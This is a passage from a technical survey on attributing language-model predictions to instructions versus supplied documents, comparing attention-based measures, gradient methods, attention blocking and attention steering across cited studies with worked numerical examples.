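The value vectors enter the measure through the gradient. In the single-number example, if each unit of output lowers the loss by $g$, the product is $0.6g$ for the instruction and $0.3g$ for the document. These are their contributions to the output, scaled by how strongly the loss responds to it. For the bridge prompt, $Y$ would be the last position and $X$ the instruction or the document. Because $S$ is a mean, it can understate the influence of a long passage with one decisive word, as per-token attention does.

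METER's questions have five answer options and come at three levels. Questions at the first level ask for a cause stated in the text, those at the second for the result of a new action, and those at the third for what would have happened if the past had been different. Li and colleagues hand-marked the evidence needed for the answer in 500 examples. They then measured the flow in Qwen3-4B from the evidence, the rest of the text and the question to the option the model chose, and from that option to the last position.

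For questions about a stated cause, the average flow from the evidence to the chosen option was 0.169 when the model answered correctly and 0.125 when it was wrong. Flow from the irrelevant text rose from 0.095 in correct answers to 0.126 in wrong ones. The five published averages for each condition sum to 1, which the formula does not require, so Li and colleagues must have rescaled them. A fall in one flow may therefore partly reflect a rise in another. The ratio of evidence flow to irrelevant-text flow partly avoids this problem. It was 1.8 for correct answers and about 1 for wrong ones. For questions about new actions, it fell only from 1.3 to 1.1.

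Li and colleagues checked the flows by blocking attention from the options to the evidence in the first 24 layers. Accuracy on stated causes fell from 0.827 to 0.579, but accuracy on the other two levels hardly changed. Blocking it in the later layers had no effect at any level. The result supports the measure's ordering, since evidence flow was strongest for stated causes, but it doesn't justify reading the scores as effect sizes. In correct answers about new actions, evidence flow was two thirds as high as for stated causes, yet blocking attention to the evidence hardly changed accuracy. Some information from the evidence may also have reached the options through the question, which stood between them.

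The absolute value in the formula discards the sign, so a token that counts against "vert" gets as much flow as one that counts equally strongly for it. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, accept this loss because they use the same product to compare steps in a model's written reasoning, and positive and negative scores within a step could otherwise cancel. They also rescale the scores at each position to sum to 1. They found that, in the deep layers, the final summaries of wrong solutions depended less on earlier reasoning than those of correct solutions did. They describe token-level scores of this kind as often noisy, which is one reason they average over whole steps.

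A gradient can also badly underestimate the effect of removing something. Suppose that only "vert" and "Green" compete, and "vert" leads by 7 points in the model's scores. Its probability is then 0.9991 and its loss is 0.0009 nats. If the instruction adds 8 points to that lead, removing it would leave "vert" trailing by 1, with a loss of 1.31 nats. But at the actual prompt, the loss changes by only 0.0009 nats per point, so the gradient predicts a rise of 8 × 0.0009, or about 0.007 nats. That is about 180 times too small.

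*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between a tangent and a secant. A tangent gives the slope at one point, and a secant gives the average slope between two points. Here the secant's slope is 1.31 / 8, or 0.164 nats per point, which gives the right total. The method runs the model with and without the tokens being measured and uses secants throughout. Integrated-gradient methods, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes, instead average the gradient at many points between the two states. In this example both approaches give the same result.

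If the only problem is that the model is already confident, every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between instruction and document stays the same but comparisons between prompts become unreliable. The ratio can also be wrong when changes inside the network are large. Removing the document changes both attention weights and value vectors, and the attention the document received must go to other tokens. A gradient for one weight leaves out these joint changes.

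### Attention rollout and Influence

Contribution weights and attention times gradient both credit the position that a head reads, even if that position got its information from another one in an earlier layer. If the question mark passes "French" from the instruction to the last position, the question mark gets the credit. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which tries to trace that credit back to the instruction.

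To score an instruction, give each of its tokens a starting score of 1 and every other token 0. Then update the score $r_n$ of each position layer by layer, using the attention weights $\hat a_{nj}$ averaged over heads:

$$r_n^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\,r_n^{(\ell-1)}+\tfrac12\sum_{j\le n}\hat a_{nj}^{(\ell)}\,r_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

The first half represents what the residual stream already held, and the second represents what attention adds. Repeating the calculation for every other span gives scores that sum to 1 at each position, so rollout yields shares directly. The method leaves out value vectors and feedforward layers, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the internal states evolve.

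Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens. They illustrated rollout on BERT models, in which every token can read tokens on both sides. Rollout has done much worse on models that write text, which have a causal mask.

Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, object to the equal split. They found that the residual stream is typically about 100 times as long as the update that attention adds to it, so rollout greatly overstates how much each layer changes a position. Their own measure, Influence, came out together with GUIDE, a method for raising attention to chosen tokens. It starts from the same scores but weights the two parts by length. With $\lambda_n^{(\ell)}$ for the length of the residual stream divided by the length of the update,

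$$f_n^{(\ell)}=\frac{\lambda_n^{(\ell)}f_n^{(\ell-1)}+\sum_{j\le n}\hat a_{nj}^{(\ell)}f_j^{(\ell-1)}}{\lambda_n^{(\ell)}+1}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, this is rollout. Take a model with 32 layers in which the last position always puts 0.2 of its attention on instruction tokens. For simplicity, keep the instruction tokens' scores at 1 and all other earlier tokens' scores at 0, and ignore the last position's attention to itself. Its rollout score is 0.10 after one layer, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it ends at about 0.20. If $\lambda$ is 100, Influence is only 0.002 after the first layer and ends at

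$$0.2\left(1-\left(\tfrac{100}{101}\right)^{32}\right)\approx0.055$$

The two measures also weight the layers differently. In this example, half of the rollout score comes from the last layer and 97% from the last five. This is odd because a model's top layers often don't need earlier tokens, as Ben Artzy and Schwartz found for questions about capital cities. Influence weights the layers almost equally, with the last counting about a third more than the first.

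Silva and colleagues tested both measures on Mistral-7B Instruct. In one task, the prompt was "Summarize in French" followed by a text of varying length, and they checked whether the summary was in French. The others were finding a fact inserted into a long text and filling in a template in JSON, a data format. The table gives the AUROC for telling successes from failures, with the correlation with success in brackets:

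| Task | Influence | Rollout | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in French | 0.74 (0.72) | 0.24 (−0.35) | 0.58 (0.13) |
| Inserted fact | 0.62 (0.12) | 0.55 (0.10) | 0.48 (−0.03) |
| JSON template | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.31 (−0.29) | 0.64 (0.23) |

Influence did well on French summaries, modestly on inserted facts and no better than raw attention on JSON. Rollout did worse than guessing on two tasks. Silva and colleagues expected an instruction to matter less as the text grew, but the rollout score of an instruction at the start of the prompt rose with length. They attribute both this rise and the negative correlation between rollout score and following the instruction to rollout's equal split.

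Rollout's AUROC of 0.24 is still informative, because reversing its ranking would give 0.76, slightly better than Influence. On JSON the reversed figure would be 0.69, also better. This could happen if rollout mainly tracked the length of the text and longer texts made the model less likely to obey. In that case, Influence might succeed partly because it was designed to fall as length increases. Comparing prompts of equal length would show whether Influence predicts anything beyond the effect of length.

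Influence is also limited by its definition, which uses the length of the update but not its direction. Suppose the residual stream is (100, 0), the update is (0, 1), and the part of the output matrix that scores "vert" uses only the second number. The update then supplies the entire score for "vert", but Influence gives it a weight of 1/101. The derivation also treats the vectors at different tokens as equally long, so the individual value vectors drop out of the formula. As a result, Influence counts the attention to an instruction token in full even if that token supplies almost nothing to the update.

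Finally, Influence leaves the score unchanged across a feedforward layer. This would be reasonable if the layer used everything at a position in proportion to how much of it was there. But a layer that turns "green" and "French" into "vert" may depend on a small trace of the instruction and write a large vector because of it. The instruction's share of the position's content should then rise, but the Influence score would stay the same.

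### The strongest route

The 2023 paper *AtMan* was an early test of rollout on models with a causal mask. It compared rollout with its own method, which changes attention to parts of the input and records the effect on the answer. Rollout had an average precision of 23.1 at finding the relevant part of a text, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method. On images, rollout put too much importance on the last two patches, which the paper tentatively attributes to the mask.

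Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, ran a more direct test on four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. In each of 576 prompts, they chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind. The measured effect was the average change in the answer's score or log-probability. Rollout's correlation with these effects ranged from −0.03 to 0.32 across tasks. Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other method, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from a token to the answer. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, it simply ranked the tokens from earliest to latest. (Dong and colleagues' flow scores measure what passes through a token, not what starts from it.)

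Rollout can favor early tokens because information from them has more routes to the answer position. In a model with 28 layers, information from the token just before that position can reach it by 28 routes, one for each layer in which it can move. From a token 100 positions back, there are about 3 × 10²⁷ routes. Rollout adds up all the routes, so many weak ones from an early token can outweigh a single strong one from a later token. This is a particular problem for comparing instructions with documents, because a system prompt usually comes first. It could also explain why rollout scores rose with text length in Silva and colleagues' study, where the instruction was at the start.

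Jin and colleagues' own measure, RIFT, uses only the best route. Each step has a resistance of $2/(\hat a_{ij}+\delta_{ij})$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the information stays at the same position and 0 if it moves. The score of a token is one divided by the lowest total resistance over all routes to the answer:

$$\text{RIFT}(s)=\left(\min_{\text{routes from } s}\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{2}{\hat a^{(\ell)}_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}\right)^{-1}$$

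Staying in place adds between 1 and 2 per layer to a route's total. If the last position never gives "French" more than 0.05 of its attention, a direct move adds at least 2 / 0.05 = 40. If the question mark gives "French" 0.2 of its attention and the last position later gives the question mark 0.2, the two moves of the relay through the question mark add 10 + 10 = 20. The other layers add about the same on both routes, so the relay has the lower total and RIFT would select it.

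RIFT's scores correlated with the measured effects of replacing tokens at 0.52 to 0.68 in the nine main tests. Those effects were noisy, since the effects of two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. On the synthetic tasks, multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient gave a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33. The best route from the token that held the answer was a single direct move in 94% to 100% of prompts. But the tasks only required copying a letter or word from a prompt of at most 307 tokens. Producing "vert" from "green" and "French" may depend more on relays through other tokens.

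Adding the lengths of the value vectors didn't improve RIFT and slightly lowered its correlation on Wikipedia passages. That seems to conflict with Cunningham and Cirone's results, but they also found that length adds much less than direction, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

RIFT alone cannot divide a prediction between instructions and documents. It ranks tokens, but its scores are not shares of a total, so summing them would favor whichever span had more tokens. The 12 test tokens also came from the supplied records and passages, not from the instructions.

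### Information flow routes and what came after

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces a prediction backward through the model, including the feedforward layers. The method starts with the final state at the last position and measures how much each incoming part contributed to it. It keeps the parts whose contribution is above a threshold, such as 1%, then repeats the process for the states they came from until it reaches the input. This produces a graph of the important connections for one prediction.

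If a state $x$ is the sum of the parts $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the importance of part $y_k$ is

$$\frac{\max(\lVert x\rVert_1-\lVert x-y_k\rVert_1,\,0)}{\sum_{m}\max(\lVert x\rVert_1-\lVert x-y_m\rVert_1,\,0)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the single-number example, suppose the residual stream already holds 3, the instruction adds 0.6 and the document adds 0.3. The importances are then 77% for the residual stream, 15% for the instruction and 8% for the document. If the document instead subtracts 0.3, they become 83%, 17% and 0%. A part that opposes the result has zero importance, whereas its contribution weight would be negative. Cunningham and Cirone also object that distances of this kind do not split the output into parts that add up to it.

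In Llama 2-7B, feedforward layers were generally more important than individual attention heads, and the last feedforward layer was very important. The comparison is uneven because the method divides each attention layer into heads but keeps each feedforward layer whole. Still, it suggests that Influence leaves out a substantial part of the computation.

Applying the threshold to each token can remove a long document's contribution. If each of 200 document tokens has an importance of 0.001, together they account for 20% of a state, but a threshold of 1% removes them all. An instruction token with an importance of 0.02 would remain. Adding up the importances in each span before applying the threshold would be better for comparing spans.

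Ferrando and Voita compared their graphs with earlier results from activation patching, which replaces internal states with those from another prompt and records how the prediction changes. On two tasks in GPT-2 Small, their method found the same specialized heads as patching had, plus others that were useful for many predictions. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

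The information flow routes method is fast because it runs no experiments on the model. For the same reason, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, classes it as non-causal. One of the benchmark's measures is how far the selected parts fall short of reproducing the full model's behavior, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, information flow routes scored from 0.22 to 0.83 depending on the task, averaging 0.59, according to figures that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes from the benchmark.

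Newer methods also handle text that the model writes before its answer. If a model writes "The bridge is green, and green in French is vert" and then answers "vert", the answer may draw mainly on that sentence. FlashTrace traces credit from such text back toward the prompt for a limited number of steps (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026). DeltaTrace instead scores the reasoning and answer together and gives each prompt token a positive or negative share of their log-probability.

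Liang and colleagues compared these methods on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. They deleted prompt tokens in each method's ranked order and measured how quickly the response became less likely. FlashTrace beat information flow routes on 12 of the 13 sets, and DeltaTrace did so on 11. The gap was large on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Information flow routes scored 0.075 there, FlashTrace 0.033 and DeltaTrace 0.028, where lower is better. Information flow routes beat DeltaTrace when a prompt asked for the values of four or eight different keys, but not when it asked for four or eight values of a single key.

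## What happens when attention to instructions or documents is blocked or raised?

A public dispute began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that averaged the vectors for a text's words, weighted by attention, and used the result to classify the text or answer a question about it. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also shuffle the weights, or construct a very different set, and the prediction hardly changed. They concluded that such weights do not show why a model made its prediction.

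In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had built the alternative weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. A real model must produce its weights for every text from one set of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention, then gave each model's weights to a simpler classifier that looked at every word separately. The original weights helped that classifier more than the alternative ones, so they carried information about which words mattered. On some datasets, however, a network that weighted all words equally did about as well as one with learned attention, so the weights could explain little in those cases.

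The two papers disagreed partly about what "explanation" means, but both tested their position by changing the attention weights and checking the prediction. Later work on transformers used the same approach. Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked attention to trace how models recall facts, a method they called attention knockout, and researchers have since applied it to instructions and documents.

### Blocking a link, step by step

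The experimenter first runs the prompt normally and records the loss on the answer. If "vert" has a probability of 0.9, its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. Next comes the choice of links to cut, each consisting of a position that reads and a position that it reads from. The experimenter adds a mask to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$\tilde a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+M_{ij}\right),\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if the link from } j \text{ to } i \text{ is cut}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

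To block attention to a token, the experimenter sets its score to minus infinity, as the causal mask already does for later tokens. The exponential of that score is zero, so the softmax divides all the weight among the remaining tokens. In the three-token example, blocking "French" changes the weights on "French", "green" and "bridge" from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The experimenter then runs the network with this block in place and records the loss on the same answer. If the probability of "vert" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss rises by ln 3, or 1.1 nats.

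Because the remaining weights are rescaled, blocking "French" removes what the head copied from that word and triples what it copies from the other two. The more attention the blocked tokens had, the larger this increase. In a head that puts 0.06 of its attention on the instruction and 0.55 on the first token of the prompt, blocking the instruction raises every other weight by 6%, while blocking the first token more than doubles the other weights.

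*Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) instead describes setting the chosen weights to zero after the softmax. Without rescaling, the other weights stay the same and the head adds less to the residual stream.

Blocking attention to any tokens might disturb a model somewhat, so a good experiment also blocks attention to the same number of random tokens. The difference between the two losses is the effect specific to the chosen tokens.

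### The last two prompt tokens in Qwen3

Wang and colleagues used this procedure on Qwen3-30B-A3B with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They scored the model's own answer, right or wrong, so the loss measures how far a block moves the model from its original answer. Hiding the question from the last two prompt tokens caused a surprisingly small loss on the first answer token: 0.43 nats, compared with 6.21 for the instruction and 3.35 for the documents. A loss of 0.43 nats would lower a probability of 0.9 only to 0.59.

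Hiding the question from the last two tokens caused only a small loss, even though the answer depends on the question, so its content must reach those tokens some other way. The documents can't carry it because they come before the question, and the causal mask stops them from attending to it. The most likely carriers are the tokens between the question and the last two. Qwen3's chat template ends every prompt with eight tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the block left the first six free to attend to the question and pass its content on. Every later token can also relay the instruction, which comes at the start of the prompt, but hiding it from the last two tokens did great damage, so those two apparently need to attend to it directly.

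When the answer could not attend to those two tokens, the stop token's log-probability fell by 20.70 nats, which divides its probability by about a billion. For the bridge prompt, the model would write "vert" and then keep writing, although it could still attend to the words "with one word".

A second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, gives clearer evidence about the instruction, which falls within the first 32 prompt tokens. Hiding these 32 tokens from the last eight prompt tokens and the answer raised the loss on the whole answer by 16.1 nats, compared with 0.42 for hiding random tokens. Hiding only the first token, an attention sink, raised it by 1.07 nats, so the sink explains little of the increase. In Qwen3, hiding the first token alone raised the loss by 40.6 nats, so the same comparison can't separate the instruction's effect from the sink's.

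The later of the two template tokens receives more attention, but cutting its experts had less effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that this token is the last in the prompt, so the model predicts the first answer token from its position. The larger weight is then the token's attention to itself, which copies content already in its residual stream. The comparison is also uneven, because cutting a token's experts degrades what is computed at that token, but other positions can still attend to it.

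### Hiding the instruction from the text or from everything after it

An instruction could shape an answer by changing how the model represents a document while reading it, or by changing what the model does with that representation when it answers. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tried to separate these two effects in Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 models.

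The study used five tasks with 5,000 items each. The model had to judge whether a text was grammatical, whether it contained a stereotype, whether its reasoning was coherent, whether it fitted everyday knowledge, or whether its last sentence followed from the story before it. Every instruction ended with a request to answer only "yes" or "no".

To see what information the model had computed internally, they trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict the correct judgment from the model's average internal vector over some tokens at one layer. If a probe succeeds, those vectors contain the information in an accessible form, whether or not the model uses it. One set of probes used vectors from the text under evaluation, and another used vectors from the answer.

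Waldis and colleagues then put the instruction first and blocked it in two ways. Hiding it from every later token lowered answer accuracy by 58 percentage points, but lowered probe accuracy by only 0.8 points on the text and 3.0 on the answer. Hiding it from the text alone lowered answer accuracy by 4 points and probe accuracy on the text again by 0.8. So the models represented the text similarly with or without the instruction, and needed the instruction mainly when answering.

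The block lowered accuracy by 58 points, from an average of about 66% with the instruction first to roughly 8%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%, so the blocked models must have mostly stopped giving a plain "yes" or "no", unless they chose the wrong one nearly every time. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that lost formatting may account for part of the drop, and they treat 58 points as an upper limit on the loss of information about the task. The score of roughly 8% suggests that lost formatting accounts for most of the drop.

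A test without blocking also supports the smaller effect. When the instruction comes after the text, the causal mask already prevents the text's tokens from attending to it. Accuracy in that order was about 63%, 3 points lower than with the instruction first. This is close to the 4-point drop from blocking, even though the model was unmodified.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond yes-or-no judgments. A model may detect that a sentence is ungrammatical without being asked, since this helps it predict the next word. Without an instruction, counting the vowels in a paragraph would help less with prediction, so being told to count them might change how the model processes the paragraph.

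### When the instruction tokens carry the document

In the experiments so far, either the instruction came first or the experiment blocked routes from the instruction to the answer. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text, using prompts in which the instruction follows the supplied material, so its tokens can attend to that material. Each prompt contained an image that supported one answer, a text that supported another and an instruction such as "You should follow the textual context rather than the visual content". In a version of the bridge example, the text would still describe the bridge as green, but a photograph would show a red one.

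Zhang and colleagues cut one group of links at a time, in windows of three layers. They kept only the candidate words for the two competing answers and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. With $P$ for these probabilities before the cut, $\tilde P$ for them afterwards and $Y_p$ for the answer that the instruction calls for, their measure is

$$\mathcal I=\operatorname{sign}\!\left[\tilde P(Y_p)-P(Y_p)\right]\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P\,\Vert\,\tilde P\right)$$

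The second factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities moved. The sign is negative if they moved away from the correct source. Suppose each answer has one candidate word, and a cut lowers "green", the correct source's answer, from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "red" from 0.1 to 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23, so the score is −0.23. The measure ignores all other words, so a cut that made the model write a whole paragraph could still score zero.

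Blocking the answer's direct attention to the relevant source barely changed the score, but blocking the instruction tokens' attention to that source lowered it sharply. In the deeper layers, blocking the answer's attention to the instruction tokens made the model follow the right source far less often. The instruction tokens therefore acted as relay tokens, collecting evidence from the supplied material and passing it to the answer.

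The instruction tokens are also close to the answer, and that alone might make them useful relays. Zhang and colleagues tested this by separating the words that name the source from the words that set the format, such as a request for a single word. Only the words naming the source mattered as relays, even when the two parts swapped places.

The effect also appeared in longer answers. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B described photographs accompanied by misleading text, cutting the links from the image to the instruction in three middle layers lowered CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, from 18.6 to 0.8. Cutting the links from the image to the caption itself left the score at 18.4.

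The internal vectors of the instruction tokens fit this account. Zhang and colleagues used the model's output matrix to convert these vectors into word scores, as if the model had to answer from that position. When the model went on to answer from the correct source, the correct candidate answer scored higher than the other about half the time in the early layers and more than 95% of the time in the deep layers. The choice between sources was usually settled at the instruction tokens, before the answer began.

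This can inflate the instruction share. In a prompt with this order, the last position may take "green" from the instruction tokens, and the measure will count that as attention to the instruction even though the content came from the document.

### What direct attention misses

When the instruction comes first, the error is in the opposite direction. If a template token relays "French", the last position's attention to that token counts towards neither the instruction nor the document, so the instruction's measured share is too low. Blocking only the direct link from the last position also misses this relayed influence.

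Gupta and colleagues measured the size of this gap by comparing two blocks. They asked four models to name the fruit in an image and then solve an unrelated maths puzzle, in a response that began "The fruit in the image is". While the model produced the fruit's name, they blocked attention to the image either from the current token alone or from every token after the image. The second block also stops the tokens in between from relaying the image. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly:

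| Model | No block | Current token blocked | All later tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

In the two 7B models, also blocking the relays lowered performance by another 18 points, so cutting only the direct link would have underestimated how much those models depended on the image. The 3B model showed no such difference, and the smallest model did better under the wider block. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smallest model's result to its errors under the narrower block, where it more often denied that there was a fruit or named something from the maths puzzle.

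Accuracy stayed well above zero even with every link to the image cut. LLaVA-OneVision 7B guessed common fruits, especially apples and bananas, and was sometimes right. The Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves once the block ended, with responses such as "not oranges, its a close-up of oranges", which the scoring counted as correct. The remaining correct answers therefore don't show that image content got through the block.

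In the same study, a model's dependence on its instruction changed as it wrote. Attention to the instruction rose at the start of the response and again when the model moved from the fruit to the puzzle. Blocking the instruction at that second point left the fruit answers intact, but the share of responses that went on to answer the puzzle fell from about 84% to 0.2% in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and 1.2% in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Measuring only at the fruit's name would have missed this later dependence. Blocking the image during the words "The fruit in the image is" did no harm in any of the four models.

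### Adding attention to an instruction

If blocking an instruction makes a model ignore it, extra attention might make the model follow it more reliably. Silva and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GUIDE. The user marks the important words, and the program adds a fixed bias, $\Delta$, to their attention scores in every layer. This multiplies their exponentials by $e^{\Delta}$, so a span $S$ with attention mass $A(S)$ ends up with

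$$A_\Delta(S)=\frac{e^{\Delta}A(S)}{1-A(S)+e^{\Delta}A(S)}$$

Here is what this does to the invented head whose instruction share was 0.20:

| Bias | First token | Instruction | Document | Instruction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

On the French summary task, Mistral-7B Instruct, a small model from 2023, wrote in French 29.4% of the time without a bias and 60.4% of the time with a bias of 2. Putting the instruction in capital letters or adding the word "Important:" before it did not noticeably help. A bias of about 1 on a fact inserted into a long text raised the rate of finding it from 87.0% to 92.1%.

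Gemma 2 2B gave similar results, with French summaries rising from 43.4% to 59.8%. For the inserted fact, however, capital letters raised the figure from 65.2% to 76.6%, almost as high as the 77.5% reached with the bias.

With a bias of 5, Gemma's rate of French summaries fell to 0.2%, and Mistral's output also got worse. The table suggests that this happens because the head puts almost all of its attention on the instruction, leaving very little for the text to be summarised or for the attention sink, which normally absorbs more than half of the head's weight.

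These results show that more attention to an instruction can make a model follow it, but not that too little attention caused the original failure. A large enough increase in attention can overcome a failure with some other cause. Another observation by Silva and colleagues suggests that measuring attention has limits. They chose the bias partly by matching the effect of capital letters on their Influence measure, but even when the two methods had similar Influence scores, the bias usually changed the output more.

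### Newer steering

Later methods are more selective about where or when they add attention. Split-softmax, which targets instructions that fade during long conversations, is a related method. Gupta and colleagues multiply the attention weights on a span by a factor $\beta$ and rescale the rest, which is mathematically the same as GUIDE with a bias of $\ln\beta$, but their new step is to apply the boost only at chosen words. In their test, an image and its caption disagreed about how two objects were arranged, and the model had to report both versions. They boosted attention to the image only when the model produced the first word of the image's arrangement, and attention to the caption only when it produced the first word of the caption's arrangement.

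The percentage of responses with both parts correct rose in all three models that they tested:

| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Right source at the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

The largest gain came in LLaVA-OneVision, which had previously attended mostly to the caption even when describing the image. This is stronger evidence than GUIDE's that misdirected attention had caused the errors. Constant boosting, in the middle column, is a weak comparison for timing because it also boosts the wrong source whenever the model describes the caption. Still, it lowered accuracy on the image itself in both 7B models, from 55.7% to 29.0% in the Qwen model, so more attention to the right source can do harm at the wrong moment.

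The method requires knowing in advance which word needs which source. Gupta and colleagues knew this because they had fixed the format of the response. An ordinary application would have to detect when each source is needed as the model writes.

Zhang and colleagues ranked individual attention heads by how far each one shifted the vectors at the instruction tokens towards the correct source, then multiplied the outputs of the top 30 by a factor. On prompts where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had used the wrong source, this corrected up to about 60% of the failures, while amplifying random heads corrected far fewer. Too large a factor again damaged the model's language.

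Setting the top 40 heads, about 5% of the total, to zero at the instruction tokens had the opposite effect, making the model follow the text about 60% less often on prompts it had previously handled correctly. Switching off 30 heads lowered the model's score on a general instruction-following test only from 66.4 to 65.3. The heads that control which source the model uses thus seem largely separate from those involved in following other instructions, and averaging over all heads would hide the distinction.

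### How far to trust a blocked model

Models aren't trained on blocked prompts, so some of the added loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than missing information. Wang and colleagues report that in Qwen3, hiding the first 32 tokens raised the loss by 31.8 nats, but hiding only the first token raised it by 40.6. This is hard to explain by missing information alone, because hiding all 32 tokens removes everything that hiding the first one does.

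Wang and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments with experts. Restoring the missing experts of the last eight prompt tokens in the first four layers raised the damage to 120% of its previous level, when it should have reduced the damage or left it unchanged. In a related test, halving the number of experts for every prompt token raised the loss on the answer from 0.22 to 1.64 nats. Restoring the last eight tokens' normal key and value vectors, while leaving their other computations reduced, raised the loss further, to 6.68 nats. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to mixtures of normal and altered states that do not normally occur in the model, and they decline to draw conclusions from them.

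How a block treats the remaining attention weights may matter as much as which tokens it removes. Gupta and colleagues found that blocking the first token throughout the response did no harm, whereas the effect in Qwen3 was 40.6 nats. Accuracy on the fruit rose slightly, although the first token had received about 30% of the attention in one of their models. The two experiments used different models and scores, but they may also have blocked attention differently. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, setting its weight to zero after the softmax changes little, while masking it before the softmax scales up everything else the head copies. A report of a blocking experiment should therefore state whether the block was applied before or after the softmax.

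Blocking random tokens as a control doesn't solve this problem, because it matches the number of blocked tokens but usually not the attention they received. A random token in a long document receives almost no attention, so blocking it leaves the other weights nearly unchanged and hardly disturbs the model. A fairer control would block other tokens that receive a similar total amount of attention. Another option is to change the prompt while keeping it normal. Waldis and colleagues did this by changing its order, and one could also replace "French" with "German" and see whether "vert" becomes "grün".

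Some changes to attention do surprisingly little damage. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) multiplied all attention scores by up to 16 in small models they designed, which makes each head put nearly all its weight on its top-scoring token. The loss rose by 16% to 27%, but the models still produced usable text. However, multiplying the scores preserves their order, whereas blocking often removes the top-scoring token.

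Compensation can cause the opposite error: a blocked instruction may seem unimportant because other heads have filled in for the ones that normally read it. Kerce and Fox note that a model can work around an intervention by shifting computation to other components. They cite McGrath and colleagues, who found in 2023 that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often partly compensated.

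Blocking components together as well as singly can expose some of the compensation by other components. Zhang and colleagues found five heads that were important for following both text and images, all in the top ten of their ranking. Switching off only those five had a negligible effect, while switching off 40 heads changed the model's behavior drastically. They conclude that the model relies on the heads specific to each source, but compensation by the remaining heads would produce the same result.

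## Can one prediction be split into an instruction share and a document share?

A statement such as "the instruction supplied 60% of this answer" assumes that the contributions of the instruction and the document add up to a total. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, write this requirement as a formula. An attribution method gives each part $i$ of the input a score $\beta_i$. It is additive if the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the real input, $y$, and its output for a baseline input, $y^0$, such as a prompt without the documents:

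$$y-y^0=\sum_i\beta_i$$

In theory, one can rescale any set of scores to sum to 100%, so that total is not evidence about the model. A percentage has its ordinary meaning only if the instruction has the same effect whether or not the document is present. The instruction's and document's shares of attention always sum to 100%, but this doesn't test whether the instruction's effect depends on the document.

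Zverev and colleagues describe instructions as a function and data as its input, which gives a reason to doubt that one prediction can be split into an instruction share and a document share. On their account, the function "say it in French" takes "green" and returns "vert". Similarly, pressing the square-root key on a calculator that shows 49 gives 7, but no percentage of the 7 comes from the key.

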